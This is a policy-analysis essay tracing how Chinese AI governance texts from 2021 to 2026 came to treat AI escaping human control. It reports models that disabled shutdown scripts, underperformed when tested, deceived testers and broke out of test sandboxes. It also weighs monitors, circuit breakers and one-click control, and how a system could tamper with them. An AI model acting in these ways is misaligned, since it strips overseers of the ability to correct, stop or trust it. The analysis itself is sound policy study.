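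TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), in the AGORA database's copy, lists two countermeasures for ethical risks. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety should have efficient emergency controls. Neither would do much about a system that had copied itself onto somebody else's computers. A proposal to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold" was more promising, because officials would know where the most capable systems were, but TC260 did not set the threshold.

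The four principles at the front of TC260's 2024 framework do not mention human control, although the framework describes the danger. Xi had used the phrase in 2023 without mentioning the danger.

### What did Framework 2.0 add?

The scenario in which AI gains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control therefore predates version 2.0, which came out in September 2025. The Straits Times reports that the new version added the possibility that AI might first go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence.

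If AI improves gradually, engineers can test each model and stop when one starts to resist them, but if it improves all at once, their last test will have been on a much weaker system, so they need a different precaution. Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues made a similar point about early tests in their 2021 article on AGI.

TC260 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation on the internet regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against losses of control that threaten human survival and development. The interpretation also referred to AI "breaking loose".

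The measures also became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes from a new appendix on trustworthy AI that lists loss of control first. In the appendix, TC260 calls for "a human control system" at "critical stages" so that humans keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

Control at critical stages is easier to achieve than control at all times. A hospital could let software prepare a thousand prescriptions a day and require a doctor's approval only for the dangerous drugs. That would satisfy the appendix, and arguably the sixteen characters too, if "always under human control" means that a person always makes the final decision on what matters. But somebody has to decide in advance which stages are critical, and the retailer's self-copying agent did its damage at a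 stage nobody had thought to include.

Circuit breakers and one-click control come closest to the right to suspend in Article 3(4). A circuit breaker normally trips automatically when a reading passes a limit, which helps if a system acts faster than people can. One-click control relies on a person noticing the problem, and neither mechanism works if the system can tamper with the switch.

Officials applied "loss of control" to AI that escapes and also, much as Li Qiang did in the Tsinghua glossary, to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Still, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes. In an official explainer quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

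Sheehan and Singer note that the framework is not binding and lists nearly thirty risks without making clear which the Party puts first. Control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding rules. Sheehan and Singer still think the framework is mainly for domestic readers, which makes it better evidence of what officials and their advisers believe. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released it at China's cybersecurity week, a few days before the United Nations General Assembly met, and the government took a different initiative to New York. Version 1.0 had also led to a draft list of technical standards within four months. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks, and one of the three grading factors is how intelligent the system is.

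### Xi's speech of July 2026

In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and the listed risks include "operational loss of control". Users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own initiative. The guidelines thus specify which humans are in charge, which the expert committee had not done in 2021.

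Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". He also called AI "a trusted tool for humanity". The expert committee had avoided the word "tool", though Xi himself had asked a few minutes earlier how people should get along with "thinking machines".

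Abuse and malicious use are things people do, so on its face the speech is no more about AI escaping human control than the 2023 initiative was. But Xi also asked governments to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", which are TC260's categories. Two months later, version 3.0 of TC260's framework gave escape from human control as an example of a secondary risk. An official who knew these categories could have understood Xi to include loss of control, while a foreign minister in the audience would probably have thought of deepfakes.

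A week after the speech, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, tied the phrase to an incident that month. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Researchers had lowered the models' safety restrictions for the test but had not given them direct internet access. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test and searched for it. Zhong compares them to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

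Zhong's commentary is mainly about machines that pursue a goal too single-mindedly, and its example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-making machine. Zhong reports that scientists disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance that AI gets completely out of control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thought people were projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people think the risk is real, and ends with Xi's sentence on human control.

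Zhong also has a political purpose, and largely blames American policy for leaving too much to the market. The commentary is therefore weaker evidence of concern about AI in general, since a writer can be alarmed by a rival's accident without worrying about similar systems at home. Chinese models have also had accidents. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the British AI Security Institute's test environment.

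### Models that refuse to stop

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped to write it under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The sixteen characters appear in Principle 1.5, in the same short paragraph as "loss of control over the behaviour of agents" (智能体行为失控), which TC260 calls a prominent risk. The rest of the paragraph follows Xi's July sentence almost word for word, including the part about abuse.

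The section on risks contains more new material. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, gain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after users told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of isolation to improve their scores and entered real systems outside.

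TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests work. In 2021 the expert committee had written that people may suspend a system at any time, apparently without considering that the system might interfere. By 2026 TC260 was treating interference as something that had already happened. One-click control, the remedy suggested a year earlier, works only if the system obeys the command.

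The preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then does the same. TC260 asks readers to be alert to whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control. At the start of the principles section, it also calls for research into internationally agreed rules on catastrophic risks from AI.

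In the same passage, however, TC260 makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The document is also still guidance. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television in *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. A company that fell short could have trouble with a regulator even without breaking a rule, but the regulator would find it hard to punish the company on that ground alone.

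### The *Qiushi* essay

The bluntest warning came in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan first describes deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military systems that leave commanders too little time to think. Qing Yuan then writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and calls this "more alarming". The article adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be a major risk to human survival.

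Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post also notes that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean no more than the current rapid progress. The stronger reading fits the essay better, because Qing Yuan also says that advanced agents are showing signs of continuous self-evolution.

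Others may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, as jacquesthibs points out. But *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November, in an extract on the challenges of global governance, so the editors evidently did not think the author had gone too far.

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. The website's companion extract repeats Xi's sentence, including the sixteen characters at its end, and calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but does not say where to draw them. Qing Yuan also says that countries should leave industry reasonable room to experiment and that nobody should impose a single model of regulation on others. Countries would start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and hold long-term talks on autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection. Neither list includes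 loss of control, the risk the essay treats as most alarming.

Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown either. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely consider AI powerful but governable. The *Qiushi* essay is compatible with that view, since a writer who thought nobody could govern AI would have little reason to end with a list of governance measures.

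Four days after the essay appeared, US President Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up joint "guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had also agreed to keep people involved when armed forces make decisions. The Chinese government published only a brief account, which adds little, according to jacquesthibs. In these accounts, human control applies only to weapons, the subject of the Foreign Ministry's December 2021 paper.

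### Should people control a superintelligence at all?

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai questioned the aim itself in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), a report they prepared for a forum at the conference where Xi spoke. The report is a think tank's work, not an official statement, though one of its advisers was a researcher from CESI, the standards institute under the industry ministry.

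Yang and colleagues reject the view of AI as a tool as short-sighted, because people who hold it expect the dangers of tools, such as misuse and accidents, and will overlook a machine that has become an actor in its own right. Yang and colleagues also doubt that confinement would work on a superintelligence. They write that people would soon find the cage open, or find that the cage had itself become a superintelligence. They conclude that the future of humans and machines is not about who controls whom, and propose a contract that both sides can renegotiate.

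They also describe a mechanism in which a monitor compares how badly the AI and a reference model predict each new piece of text while the AI works. If *p* is the probability that the AI gave to the piece *x* and *q* is the probability that the reference model gave it, the monitor adds up log *q*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*) over the whole exchange. When the total passes a threshold, the monitor treats the AI as morally puzzled and stops it. A second program then marks any conflicting commands, such as "save the life" and "protect the patient's privacy", as both true and false, so that the contradiction does not spread through the AI's reasoning. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, scientists and members of the public makes the final decision, which becomes a new rule for the system.

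The paper keeps a form of human control despite its conclusion, because the committee gives people the last word. But the monitor measures surprise, and a system can do something terrible in a situation it predicts well. Even if the monitor met the target of catching at least 90% of ethical conflicts, as many as one in ten could pass without any person hearing of it, which falls short of "always". A system that wanted to avoid the committee would also have good reason to tamper with the monitor.

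Elsewhere, the report seems to drop the idea that humans have the final say. It proposes that when the parties revise the contract, a person who has refused all AI enhancement should have the same voting weight as a superintelligence. It argues that an unequal contract would be a command, which people could not enforce against something much stronger than they are. However, the report does not specify how many votes a superintelligence gets if it copies itself, so a superintelligence might be able to outvote humanity by running more copies.

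The Fudan report asks how people would keep control over AI more capable than themselves. Xi, TC260 and Qing Yuan all demand permanent human control, but none of them explains how to maintain it over such systems.

### What changed and what stayed vague?

| Text | Issuer | Danger in the text | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | advisory expert committee | unspecified ethical risks | rights to refuse, leave and suspend |
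| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping | misuse by people; risks that are hard to foresee | explainable and traceable technology |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260 | AI that copies itself and tries to seize control | emergency controls; registration of powerful systems |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the emergency response centre | the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | human control system; circuit breakers |
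| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | abuse; inherent and secondary risks | laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 | agents out of control; models that refuse to shut down | the measures in Xi's speech, with an appendix on agents |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Party theory journal | AI with its own goals; threat to human survival | the measures in Xi's speech, with red lines |

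The phrase came to be used by higher-ranking issuers, though the rise was not steady, and the highest-ranking texts are the least specific about the danger. Xi has never mentioned an AI escaping in the sentences that contain the phrase, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remarks of April 2026 were similarly general. The detailed descriptions come from a standards committee and a journal essay, whose writers can be frank because they commit the government to less.

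It is still unclear which humans should have control. The guidelines on agents give users the final decision, Framework 2.0 leaves it to "humans", and Xi's laws and warning systems are made by governments. Sheehan and Singer suggest that officials may not see much difference, since an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. But the difference matters to users. If an agent is deleting a user's files and the state can stop it but the user cannot, the agent is still under human control in Xi's sense.

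### An early warning or an old phrase?

The 2021 wording later appeared alongside warnings about human survival, for which there are two possible explanations. The expert committee may already have had this concern and stated it briefly, or officials may have given a general phrase about control a new meaning after ChatGPT made advanced AI seem close.

The best evidence for an early worry is the article on AGI that Huang Tiejun wrote with Liu Yuqing and others around June 2021. Qing Yuan's warning in *Qiushi* is nearly a summary of it. Huang had sat on the expert committee, and Zeng, another member, had included superintelligence in the Beijing AI Principles in 2019. The worry therefore existed in China before ChatGPT.

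That evidence concerns the worry about escaping AI, not the meaning of the phrase. If the committee had meant the sixteen characters as a warning about that danger, the first officials to reuse them might be expected to mention it. Xi's drafters did not in 2023, even though they were writing about AI risks for an international audience almost a year after ChatGPT's release. They put the phrase among requirements for explainable and traceable technology, which suggests they saw it as a technical requirement.

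Officials in 2023 could have adopted the committee's phrase without adopting anyone's reasons for it, so the identical wording is only limited evidence of shared reasoning. TC260, Zhong Yan and Qing Yuan all repeated Xi's sentence of July 2026, with its list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They repeated it because it was Xi's, and they placed it beside dangers he had not mentioned.

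The second explanation therefore describes the official texts better, though "after ChatGPT" makes the change sound quicker than it was. The possibility of AI escaping human control appeared in an official framework almost two years after ChatGPT, and only as a distant one. AI refusing to shut down appeared in 2026, after companies had reported it. Autonomous agents, and accidents such as the one at Hugging Face, probably did more than chatbots to give the phrase its present meaning.

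But "new content" is slightly misleading too, because the 2021 wording already covered the new cases. A landlord's ban on dangerous animals applies to a tenant's python even if the landlord was thinking of dogs. Likewise, an agent that disabled its own shutdown script would have breached Article 3(4) on the day the committee published it, whether or not any member had imagined this. Later officials only had to notice a way of breaking the rule that some of the committee's own scientists had been writing about for years.
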